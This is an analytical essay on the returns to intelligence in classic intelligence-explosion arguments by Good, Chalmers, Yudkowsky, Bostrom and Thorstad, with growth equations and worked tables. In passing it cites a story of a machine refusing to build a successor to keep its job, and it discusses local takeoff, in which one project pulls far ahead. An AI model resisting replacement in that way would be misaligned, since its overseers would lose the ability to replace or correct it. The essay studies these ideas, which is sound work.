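# Returns to intelligence in the classic arguments for recursive self-improvement: Good, Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom

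## What a self-improvement argument has to assume about returns

An intelligence explosion is rapid, sustained growth in machine intelligence from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a more capable system, which then helps build the next. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965, reasoning that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. The philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson later debated the idea, when AI systems contributed almost nothing to AI research. AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, as Chan, Winter and colleagues note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

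In its simplest form, the claim is that smarter machines build smarter machines. This alone doesn't determine how fast or how far intelligence grows. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks from AI, makes the same point when it says that a feedback structure "supplies no growth law by itself". If each machine takes a month to design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence reaches almost ten times its starting level after two years, or 24 rounds. If the gain instead halves each round, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, every machine still builds a smarter one, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above where it began. If the gain stays at 10% but each round takes five years, the same tenfold rise takes 120 years.

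The claim leaves out the returns to intelligence, meaning how much further improvement in AI a given gain in intelligence produces when applied to AI research. Positing a return means assuming one, like the 10% above. Modeling a return means writing it as a function and deriving what follows, while estimating it means fitting its value to data.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates how many times the supply of automated research labor doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, holding the number of chips and human researchers fixed. If this return is above one, each doubling of effort produces more than enough labor for the next and progress can speed up, but if it is below one, each doubling produces too little and progress slows. For progress to speed up, a second return, which tracks how fast AI takes over the tasks that only humans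 can do, must also exceed one. Using data on recent AI progress, Tadepalli estimates the first return at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, so the data can't yet show whether it is above or below one. An argument that assumes a return without estimating it gives no such interval, which makes it easy to mistake the assumed value for a known one.

Definitions of "recursive self-improvement" vary. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, which the company said in June 2026 it had not achieved. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical treatment, uses it for any AI help with AI research, even when humans still do nearly all the work or the gains soon diminish. The broad sense is better for thinking about returns, because full automation doesn't guarantee large returns.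 A machine could build its successor entirely alone and the successor might be only slightly better.

The meaning of "explosion" varies even more. Chan and colleagues use it to mean that AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word for capabilities that go to infinity in a finite time. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore, 2011) would count a climb to a thousand times the human level even if it took a century.

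### The feedback equation

The simplest way to make a return explicit is an equation for the growth of intelligence:

dI/dt = a × I^m

Here I is the level of machine intelligence, as a multiple of its starting level, and dI/dt is the rate at which it rises, in units per year. The constant a is that rate at the start, when I = 1. The exponent m represents the assumption about returns. Doubling I multiplies the rate of progress by 2^m, so a machine twice as intelligent makes progress twice as fast if m = 1 and no faster if m = 0.

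The parameter m is a net figure because a smarter machine does more research but also faces harder problems, since earlier machines and people have already made the easy discoveries. If research output rises in proportion to I while the difficulty of the next improvement rises with the square of I, then m = 1 − 2 = −1, and progress slows down even though the machines keep getting better at research.

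The equation is old. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, discusses it as a model of growing knowledge, and Bostrom's later equation, which divides effort by resistance, is related to it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats it as the usual starting point for recent work on AI, but writes the exponent as r, which growth models also use for a different quantity.

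Take I = 1 at the start and a = 1 per year. The time needed to reach level I is then (I^(1−m) − 1) / (1 − m) years, or the natural logarithm of I in the special case m = 1. Five values of m give five very different histories:

| m | Years to reach 10 | Years to reach 100 | Each doubling of I, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.99 | takes half as long |
| 1 | 2.3 | 4.6 | takes the same time |
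| 0.5 | 4.3 | 18 | takes 1.4 times as long |
| 0 | 9 | 99 | takes twice as long |
| −1 | 49.5 | about 5,000 | takes four times as long |

With m = 2, intelligence passes every finite level within the first year and becomes infinite at exactly one year. This infinity need not be taken literally. Sandberg treats such infinities as a sign that the model no longer applies and that some factor it omits is about to dominate. The model can still describe the growth well up to that point.

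Smarter machines build smarter machines in all five rows. The value of I never falls, and it eventually passes any given level, but the time it takes to reach 100 differs by a factor of about 5,000 between the top and bottom rows. Which rows count as an explosion depends on the definition. Only m = 2 qualifies under Cunningham and colleagues' definition. Loosemore's one-century criterion also includes m = 0.5, since that curve reaches 1,000 after 61 years, even though every doubling on the way takes longer than the last.

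The speed of growth depends on a as well as on the exponent m. If a is 10 per year, the m = 0.5 curve reaches 100 in 1.8 years. If a is 0.1, the supposedly explosive m = 2 curve takes 9.9 years. So an argument that growth will accelerate does not show that it will be fast. Growth can also be fast without accelerating. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that a tenfold speedup, with no change in the shape of the curve, would fit a decade of human-only progress into each year.

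### What goes into the exponent

The single number m combines several assumptions. Anyone who argues for or against an intelligence explosion has to take a position, explicitly or implicitly, on each of the following.

1. A measurable quantity that grows. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has nothing like a temperature scale, on which one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. This isn't pedantry, because m depends on the scale. Let I grow exponentially, so that m = 1, and then measure the logarithm of I instead. The machines and the dates are the same, but growth is now linear and m = 0. Chess programs are a real case: *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that they have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, the standard chess score, and exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A run to infinity does survive the switch to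 logarithms. It doesn't survive every switch, though. The average time between a system's errors can go to infinity while its accuracy merely reaches 100%.

2. The size of each gain. Cunningham and colleagues work with elasticities, meaning the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. In their basic model, progress accelerates if two effects add up to more than one. One is the direct effect of past discoveries on the rate of new ones, which in industries from agriculture to semiconductors is well below one. The other runs through AI: better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of that loop is the product of its two steps. Say the direct effect is 0.4. If each step in the AI loop has an elasticity of 0.7, the loop adds 0.49 and growth slows down. If each has 0.8, the loop adds 0.64 and growth accelerates. These numbers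 are only illustrative, but they show how small a disagreement about each step can flip the conclusion.

3. Whether the gains persist. The equation keeps m constant forever, and that is a strong assumption. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, spells out a skeptical case in which an AI that invests an amount of work w in itself gets back only the logarithm of w, then the logarithm of w plus that first return, and so on. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the successive returns are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, and the process has stalled by the third round. Less drastically, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves some part of the work that has a low ceiling. Low-level code that already runs at 50% efficiency can only double. A measured burst of acceleration is therefore evidence about the stretch over which someone measured it,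 and projecting it further takes an assumption about the shape of the whole curve.

4. The time each round takes. The equation makes improvement continuous, whereas real AI systems arrive in generations. Keep m = 2 but let each round last a full year, with the machine adding the square of its current level at the end of it. Intelligence then goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806. That is extremely fast, but it passes 10 only in the third year instead of the first, and it never becomes infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves the general result: growth to infinity in finite time requires rounds that shrink toward zero quickly enough, however large the gain per round. How short rounds can get depends on what the AI is improving. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* puts the shortest lags in software, where a round means training a new model, and the longest in chip production,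 where it means building a factory. Even training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.

5. The other inputs. AI research also uses computing power, experiments and data, and extra intelligence may not replace them. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary steps of equal cost, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step becomes free, the total cost merely halves. Loosemore asks how much of research speeds up when you throw large amounts of intelligence at it, and hopes that a clever enough experimenter would find quick substitutes for slow experiments, while admitting that nobody can fully know this in advance. For current AI the open question is more specific. If useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data that Chan and colleagues review suggest that software improvements alone could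 not produce an explosion. If researchers can learn enough from small experiments, that obstacle weakens. The evidence doesn't settle which is true.

6. What extra intelligence achieves in the outside world. The loop only needs AI that is good at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues separate these "narrow" capabilities from the "broad" ones that raise economic output, and show that the first can accelerate without the second. That seems a live possibility, since a machine can test a change to training code quickly and get a clear answer, which is not true of most work. Broad ability may not be enough either. Chan and colleagues observe that even generally superhuman systems could find themselves waiting for experiments, supply chains and regulators. An AI that designs a vaccine in an afternoon still needs someone to manufacture it, ship it and inject it.

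7. Whether gains stay within one project. Sandberg distinguishes a local takeoff, in which a single entity or small group pulls away, from a global one that lifts the whole economy. Returns bear on this directly. Take two projects that follow the same equation with a = 1, one of which starts five weeks (0.1 years) after the other. The leader is about 10% ahead when the rival begins. With m = 1 it stays about 10% ahead. With m = 0.5 the lead has shrunk to 1% by the time the leader reaches 100. With m = 2 the rival is at 9 when the leader reaches 100, so a five-week head start has become an elevenfold advantage. All of this supposes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. If ideas, staff or the models themselves spread between projects, even m = 2 need not leave one of them far ahead, so a local takeoff needs an assumption about secrecy as well as one about returns.

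## I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine

The argument first appears at the end of *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture Good gave at IBM in December 1958. Most of the lecture is about the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped to train by reinforcing correct responses. On the last page, Good wrote that once people had a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could have it design a better one. At that point an "explosion" would "clearly" occur. He predicted that machines would take over all the problems of science and technology and nobody would need to work. He thought the result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race.

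In the lecture, Good also thought it probable that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near a "critical size". If so, only a very short time would separate a world with no very good machine from a world with a great many exceedingly good ones. He gave no evidence for this threshold, and he thought that simulating intelligence on ordinary computers would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. The threshold has not held up well, since AI systems became useful in research before any of them could far surpass people at everything. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays of coding-agent running time for every human workday in mid-August 2026, with people still steering the work.

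The famous version appeared six years after the printed lecture, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1965). The paper is based on talks Good gave in 1962 and 1963, and it cites three of his earlier pieces on the explosion, the oldest a book review from 1951. Very little of the paper is about the explosion. It runs to about fifty pages before the appendix, and the section containing the passage is four pages long and also covers chess programs, neurons linked by radio and the possibility that some whales are ultraintelligent.

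Much of the rest of Good's paper is a theory of how brains store meaning. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that a thought corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that fire together. Good added "subassemblies", smaller groups that several assemblies can share and that stay active for some seconds after the assembly stops. On this theory, the physical form of a sentence's meaning is the set of subassemblies it leaves active, which influence what the person thinks next.

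Good argued that brains store meanings because this requires fewer links. Suppose people can express every proposition in 100 sentences, and a brain stores each sentence separately. To link two propositions, it needs 100 × 100 = 10,000 links, while a brain that stores meanings needs one. The 100 was a pure guess, but such a reduction mattered to him because he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be a very large and very expensive artificial neural network.

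### The passage as an argument

The passage itself is only a few lines long. Its steps are:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

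Call the first ultraintelligent machine M1 and its successors M2, M3 and so on.

Step 2 is hard to dispute, but it covers less than it seems to. Designing a machine is an intellectual activity, but finding out whether the design works is only partly one. Good recognized this earlier in the paper, where he says that choosing the network's parameters will take the usual mixture of "speculation, theory, and experiment". He also expected the experiments on his own theory to be laborious and expensive. A machine that thinks far better than any engineer may need fewer experiments, but it still has to wait for their results.

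Step 3 is the strongest part of the argument. People designed M1, and M1 is far better at design than they are, so it can design a machine better than any they could, including M1. This step has two small gaps. First, M1 might already be as good as a machine can be, though that is hard to believe of a first attempt. Second, the definition compares M1 with any one person, but building M1 probably took a whole field. A machine slightly better than the best engineer would not necessarily outdo ten thousand engineers, so "far" in the definition has to mean better by enough to outdo the whole field.

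*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) makes a formal objection to step 3. It ranks machines by ordinals, numbers that continue the count past infinity. A machine that designs another presumably knows the new machine's code and knows that the mathematics the new machine asserts is true. Given that knowledge, the designer must rank above its design, so no machine working alone can design a more intelligent one. Because a decreasing sequence of ordinals always ends, even a chain of ever weaker machines must stop somewhere. The result allows an exception when several machines collaborate. Its weak point is the assumption about what a designer knows. People who train a neural network have its code but no guarantee that what it asserts is true. Good expected the same of his machine, a network that would learn semantics by reinforcement, much as a child does,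 without its makers having solved the subject first. The proof therefore does little to weaken the case for the kind of machine he had in mind.

Step 4 goes beyond the argument's premises because it needs the process to repeat, and the passage describes only one round. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the repetition implicit, though Good says in his introduction that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones. He also considers one way the repetition could stop. He mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job, and he replies that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

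That addresses the machine's motives but not its ability. M1 can outdo its makers because it is, by definition, far better at design than they are, but the definition includes no comparison between M2 and M1. M2 might be better than M1 at physics and translation but no better at designing machines, in which case the chain ends there. For the argument to repeat, each machine has to be better than its predecessor at design in particular, and by enough to improve what it builds.

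### Endless improvement that goes nowhere

Even if all of that holds and every machine designs a better one forever, the size of the gains is still open. Steady gains of 10% compound without limit, but gains that start at 10% and halve each time level off about 21% above M1, with nearly all of that rise coming from the first four successors. In both cases, every machine is better than the last, as step 3 requires.

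*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) uses a similar series in which the system improves itself endlessly but never more than doubles its intelligence. The arithmetic is still correct. To show that real AI behaves like this, the paper notes that most systems up to then had made quick early gains and then run into great difficulty, but that evidence looks much weaker now.

A reply, *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), points out that gains can shrink and still add up without limit. The standard example is the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which eventually passes any number. Diminishing returns therefore do not by themselves rule out an explosion. But this gives Good's argument little help, because an explosion needs gains that shrink much more slowly than the terms of this series. Suppose successive generations improve by 10%, then 10%/2, 10%/3, 10%/4 and so on. Intelligence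 then has no ceiling, but it takes about 620 generations to double and about six billion to rise tenfold. At one generation a month, that is 52 years and about 500 million years.

It also needs generations that don't take too long. Keep the gain at a steady 10% and let the first generation take one month:

| Time each generation takes | Passes 10 times M1 after | Passes 100 times M1 after |
|---|---|---|
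| 1.1 times shorter than the last | 10 months | 10.9 months |
| always one month | 25 months | 49 months |
| 1.1 times longer than the last | 8.2 years | 88 years |

All three rows have the same sequence of machines. In the first row, infinitely many generations fit into 11 months. In the last row, each machine is 10% better at everything but faces a problem that takes 10% longer, and intelligence rises linearly. Nothing in the 1965 passage determines which row applies. Good expected people to teach the first machine as they would a child, which suggests a slow start, although he also wanted it to be good at language so that its instructor could teach it rapidly.

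Li and colleagues have turned Good's idea into a mathematical model, which they call a "Good process". Improvements arrive at random moments, at a rate that depends on the capability already reached. Each multiplies capability by more than one, so capability never falls. The outcome depends on the returns parameter r, which measures the returns to research labor relative to how fast new ideas get harder to find. They prove that capability is certain to reach infinity in a finite time if r is above one, and that it never does if r is one or less. This holds whatever the typical size of an improvement, provided that size doesn't drift over time. If improvements feed back into research only after a fixed delay, capability never becomes infinite even when r is above one, just as it never does with rounds of fixed length. The number of digits in the capability figure can still grow exponentially,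 however.

### What Good put numbers on

Good based his valuation of the machine on C. F. Carter's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100 billion or more to the world. He suggested that an ultraintelligent machine was worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, though he admitted that the value might be negative. He doubted that anyone would invest more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million. At those figures, the investment would break even if the chance of success were one in a billion.

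Good estimated that the human cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of synapses. He expected computers to pulse perhaps a million times faster than the brain, but still thought the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with a vast number of parts working at once. He wasn't certain, because neurons are unreliable and a machine with reliable components might need fewer operations. At ten dollars per neuron, simulating all of a person's neurons would cost about $100 billion.

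In the 1958 lecture, Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", so it would arrive between 1972 and 1988. By 1965 he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. No one built one by then, but none of the four steps in his argument depends on the date.

These figures cover the first machine's price, parts, arrival date and value to people, but none of them is a return to intelligence. Good comes closest to giving one in his answer to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of only average intelligence would be a bad buy, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build one, they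 could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

Good assumed this return without deriving it, and it is very generous, since a single doubling of the budget takes the machine from ordinary ability to far beyond everyone. Elsewhere in the paper, he says the hardest part comes early. He found a baby's ability to become familiar with objects and speech sounds more remarkable than anything it learns later, so he expected most of the struggle to lie in building a machine with the intelligence of an ape. If he was right, getting from ordinary human ability to ultraintelligence could take little work.

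Even so, it is the return on money for only one step. If every further doubling of the cost buys another jump of the same size, the machine after the first jump costs twice as much as the human-level machine, and the machine after the tenth costs 1,024 times as much. An explosion then depends on whether the machines' own work lowers the cost faster than the doublings raise it, which Good did not discuss.

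### The large first step

The best defense of Good is that his argument doesn't depend on many small improvements adding up. His first machine, M1, far surpasses every human by definition, so human intelligence is already far behind before M1 designs anything. Even if each gain is half the previous one, M1's successors end up 21% above a machine that no human could match. His other famous conclusion, that M1 is the last invention people need ever make, also survives. It requires only that M1 invent better than people do and, as Good stipulated, be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

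If M1 is far better at design than the people who made it, M2 may also be much better than M1. If that first gain is 100% instead of 10%, and the later gains halve as before, the sequence levels off at about 4.8 times M1. That is still a ceiling, but many people would call the climb to it an explosion if the generations were short.

The defense can't explain how anyone gets to M1. Good starts his argument after people have already done the hardest part, and he doesn't discuss how far a weaker machine could help them do it. His premises don't cover AI systems that help with research today without far surpassing everyone.

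Yudkowsky made a related complaint in 2013, when he called Good's starting condition "sufficient, but far more than necessary". A machine needs to be good at building AI, but not at, say, charming people. His upper bound for the starting point was a "fast parallel von Neumann": a machine equal to the mathematician John von Neumann that could pursue computer science for longer, and along more lines at once, than any earlier designers had. If that machine couldn't improve on itself, he reasoned, neither could people.

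He guessed that the true starting point was well below this. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, by trying an enormous number of organisms, so a machine less clever than human computer scientists might manage by searching through many more designs than they can. He also allowed that a machine might contribute almost nothing until it can do real computer science, much as mice would struggle to improve mice. He said his estimate was based mostly on ignorance.

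Yudkowsky's weaker machine could be built sooner than Good's, but its first gain would be smaller. A machine that can only just improve on its makers' work might begin with a gain of 2%. If each later gain is half the one before, it finishes about 4% ahead. If the gains hold steady at 2%, it passes ten times its starting level after 117 generations. Whether the weaker machine improves greatly therefore depends almost entirely on the returns in later generations.

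## Chalmers's proportionality thesis and the demand for evidence

The process Good describes repeats only if each machine is meaningfully better than its predecessor at designing machines, a requirement he left unstated. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, made it an explicit premise and called it the proportionality thesis. He thought academics had neglected the intelligence explosion, perhaps because it sounded so speculative, and he wanted anyone who rejected the conclusion to have to say which premise was false.

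He distinguishes three levels. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three steps:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each step also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops a system from using its ability to build intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or lack of interest. Chalmers bases step 1 on the prospect of simulating a human brain and on the fact that evolution produced intelligence without foresight.

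### From AI to AI++

Step 2 depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, since doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar problem because making an already accurate copy more accurate doesn't make it smarter, although people could run it faster or modify it. Chalmers expected direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution all to be extendible. Step 2 requires only one modest improvement, from the human level to slightly above it.

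Step 3 requires much more, because each new system must surpass its maker by at least as much as the first AI+ system surpassed its own makers. Chalmers gets this from the proportionality thesis, which he considers the most crucial assumption in the argument. According to the thesis, whenever intelligence rises, the ability to design intelligent systems rises at least in proportion. Chalmers adds the qualification "or increases of a certain sort", so the thesis may hold only for some kinds of gain.

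The proportionality thesis supplies a step missing from Good's passage. Suppose AI1 is 10% more intelligent than its makers. By the thesis, its best design is 10% better than their best design, which was AI1 itself. So AI2 is 10% better than AI1, AI3 is 10% better than AI2, and so on.

The thesis has very little slack, however. Put the makers at level 1, and suppose that the best successor any system can design has a level of 1.1 × (the designer's level)^p. The thesis requires p to be at least 1. Small departures from that value change the outcome completely:

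| p | Highest level the chain can reach | Generations needed to pass 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | no limit | 19 |
| 1 | no limit | 49 |
| 0.98 | 117 | 168 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | never |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | never |

With p = 0.9, doubling a designer's intelligence makes its best design 87% better, but the chain still stops at 2.6 times the human level, where a machine can design its equal and nothing better. That limit assumes AI1 is 10% more intelligent than its makers. If AI1 is twice as intelligent as they are, the chain passes 100 times the human level after 11 generations and stops at about 1,000 times that level.

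Chalmers doubted that the thesis would hold for all systems and without limit, so he required only that it hold for some class of systems that people can build, for one particular size of gain, and for a limited number of generations, say 100. If AI++ means 100 times human intelligence, then 100 successive gains of 4.7% would be enough. Later critics often overlook how much less this version assumes.

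Chalmers first defines δ, the size of the gain, as a difference in intelligence, and only later suggests treating it as a ratio. Only the ratio fits the word "proportionate". Starting from the human level, reaching 100 times that level takes 990 generations if each system is better than the last by a tenth of the human level, but 49 if each is 10% better than the last.

Whether the thesis is true also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Suppose the best human scores 10 and a machine reaches 1,000 through a series of 10% gains. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, those scores become 1 and 3, and the gains start at 4% and shrink to 1.4%. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* later raised this as a quibble against talk of exponential growth in intelligence. Chalmers had already accepted the point and restricted his argument to scales that agree with intuition. But intuition is little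 help here, since hardly anyone has a firm sense of what it would mean to be 40 times as intelligent as Einstein.

The thesis also covers only the size of each gain, not its timing, so Chalmers supports "soon after" with a separate premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain. He describes an extreme case in which each generation takes two years of the machines' own time and produces a successor 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. Infinitely many generations would then fit into four calendar years. He expects physics to stop such a process, but only far above the human level.

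### What he offered in support

Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of the structural obstacles, the ways self-amplification itself might fail. His example is a sequence of gains that halve each time. In a one-paragraph reply, he says he thinks a 10% increase in intelligence would probably bring all sorts of breakthroughs, so that the next gain would be well above 10%. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. He adds that even if returns do diminish, a small gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects.

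Chalmers says more about whether there is room above the human level. He argues that it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the maximum. Dead ends are also less likely when designs can vary in an enormous number of ways, and a designer can jump to a promising design without passing through every intermediate step. These are reasonable points about how high intelligence can go, but they don't show how much harder each further gain becomes.

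In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) answered 26 commentaries on his paper. He counted about seven wholehearted skeptics among the commentators, only three of whom engaged with his premises in detail. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had objected that a series of ever smaller gains can reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out, since every system in the series must surpass the last by at least δ. He is right about the definitions, but they don't show that such a series can exist. Chalmers acknowledged this by pointing to the premise that each system will produce the next, which rests on the proportionality thesis.

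He also restated the thesis more cautiously, as the claim that among systems of a certain class, a gain of δ in intelligence yields a gain of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design. He called it a "mild disappointment" that none of the commentators had concentrated on the thesis, because he thought his argument might largely depend on it. He offered no new evidence for it. He again fell back on speed, this time combined with numbers. He argued that a system that achieved in one second what the Manhattan Project's scientists achieved in five years would be far beyond people, even if its algorithms were not much better than a brain's. He wrote that the gap would be at least as large as that between a human and a dog, if not that between a human and a mouse.

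The reply also contains a useful parody of the argument. A teacher in an audience at Berkeley had pointed out that teaching teachers is a kind of teaching. So a "superteacher" could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, leading to a teaching explosion that nobody expects. A teacher who is 10% better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and Chalmers suspected that the limits of the brain would make returns diminish. He noted that a defender could say designing AI is different. That may be true, but then the argument depends entirely on the difference, because the two cases have the same logical form.

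### Programming ability instead of intelligence

Some critics deny that intelligence is a single thing that can be measured. Chalmers therefore restates the argument using two capacities, G and H, instead of intelligence. G is an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming. H is a capacity people care about, such as the ability to do science, that increases when G increases enough. If people can build systems with more G than they have, then G explodes and H increases with it.

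This avoids the dispute about general intelligence and makes the claim easier to test, since programming ability is much easier to measure. But the question about returns remains, because the claim still depends on the proportionality thesis, now applied to programming ability instead of intelligence. By definition, G amplifies itself only if a 10% rise in G always brings at least a 10% rise in the highest G that a system can build into another.

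The new version also needs a second return, from G to H, though this return can be weak. In Chalmers's example, a 100-fold rise in H requires a 1,000-fold rise in G. If G grows by 10% per generation, that takes 73 generations, instead of the 49 needed if H rose in proportion to G. Some capacities may hardly increase with G at all. He doubts that better designers would be happier, though they might be better at creating happy systems. He leaves open how strong these correlations are, but expects enough of them to make any explosion interesting.

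### Thorstad's case against the growth premise

The sustained examination that Chalmers had hoped for came twelve years after his reply. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the hypothesis that machine intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

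He stresses how strong this claim is. Even exponential growth can be slow. At 2% a year, a thousandfold rise takes about 350 years. Rapid growth also tends to end. In 1960, a well-known model extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population to infinity by 2026. Instead, growth slowed, and the projections Thorstad cites have the population leveling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. One is that extraordinary claims, meaning claims that were improbable to begin with, need extraordinary evidence. The other four are about growth.

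Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find, and compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. He cites falling research productivity in medicine, farming and computer chips, and argues that replacing the researchers with machines wouldn't help, because the problems themselves get harder. Even a small decline becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. The table above supports this last point, since lowering p from 1 to 0.9 reduces growth from unlimited to a factor of 2.6.

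If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work can be sped up without limit and the rest can't be sped up at all, the whole algorithm runs at most ten times faster. Mines, power plants and chip factories are obvious candidates for similar bottlenecks in AI progress. Such bottlenecks are a good argument against unlimited growth but a weaker one against dangerous growth, because if the same arithmetic applied to AI research, progress could still be ten times faster.

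Thorstad also cites physical limits. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These limits are real, but most of his examples are about hardware, and an explosion might come from better software running on existing chips. Chalmers counts resource limitations among his defeaters, and his conclusion is only about what happens without defeaters, so a shortage of energy would stop the explosion without refuting his argument. This condition makes his argument easier to defend but less informative about whether an explosion will happen.

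Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements.

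This is the least secure of the five because it depends on the scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that a steady climb in the Elo ratings used for chess and Go is also exponential growth in the odds of beating a given opponent, so the improvement looks linear partly because of the choice of scale. But anyone who prefers the exponential scale still has to show that a doubling on that scale doubles a system's ability to design AI, and chess ratings provide no evidence of that.

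### Turing as a single data point

Thorstad treats Chalmers's remark about 10% gains leading to breakthroughs as a restatement of the thesis rather than a defense of it, which leaves the example of Turing as the only evidence. He objects that the example comes from a single moment, and that the moment was favorable because easy discoveries were still available at the birth of computing. Skeptics can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall.

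The example also confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Restricting the example to design ability doesn't help, because Turing's machines had little or none and so don't show one designer producing a better designer. His achievement may also suggest that his design ability was far above average, in which case a large difference in ability produced a large result.

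These objections succeed. The Turing example can't support a claim about dozens of generations, and Chalmers gave no other direct evidence of proportionate returns. Thorstad is a little ungenerous about the thesis itself. He quotes it without the words "or increases of a certain sort", which leave room for gains in some narrower ability, and he says little about the version that covers only a limited number of generations. But a restricted premise also needs evidence, and neither of Chalmers's papers provides much.

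Thorstad also examines Nick Bostrom's reasons for expecting AI to become easy to improve. He finds some plausible, such as training on larger collections of text, but thinks their effects would be too small to produce an intelligence explosion. Others, such as the possibility of a single brilliant software insight, seem to him to restate the hope that AI will become easy to improve. He argues that the rest are based on a misreading of the history of computer hardware.

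### How far growth has to go

One good reply to Thorstad is that an explosion doesn't have to last. Some limit will almost certainly end any period of accelerating growth, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the limit may be many times higher than the starting point. Population growth illustrates this point and Thorstad's warning equally well. The forecast of infinity was absurd, but before growth slowed, the human population had risen from a few million when farming began to billions.

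Chalmers's argument requires even less, because it can succeed without any acceleration in percentage terms. With 10% gains per generation and two generations a year, AI systems would pass 100 times the human level in about 25 years, which is still "within decades". Thorstad's objection to sustained acceleration therefore doesn't apply to this weaker conclusion, though his doubts about constant returns do.

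*Rebooting the singularity*, by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author, makes a similar argument in response to recent skeptics. It argues that a weak version of the hypothesis is much easier to defend than a strong one and nearly as worrying for safety. The abstract of a talk called *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change AI capabilities within a short time in ways that matter for safety.

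Another reply is that ideas do get harder to find, but the researchers looking for them may no longer be human. A chemist who discovers a drug doesn't become a better chemist, and past researchers in general couldn't use their discoveries to redesign their own minds. An AI system that finds a better way to train AI can help produce a better researcher, or many more researchers for the same money. The outcome then depends on whether the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

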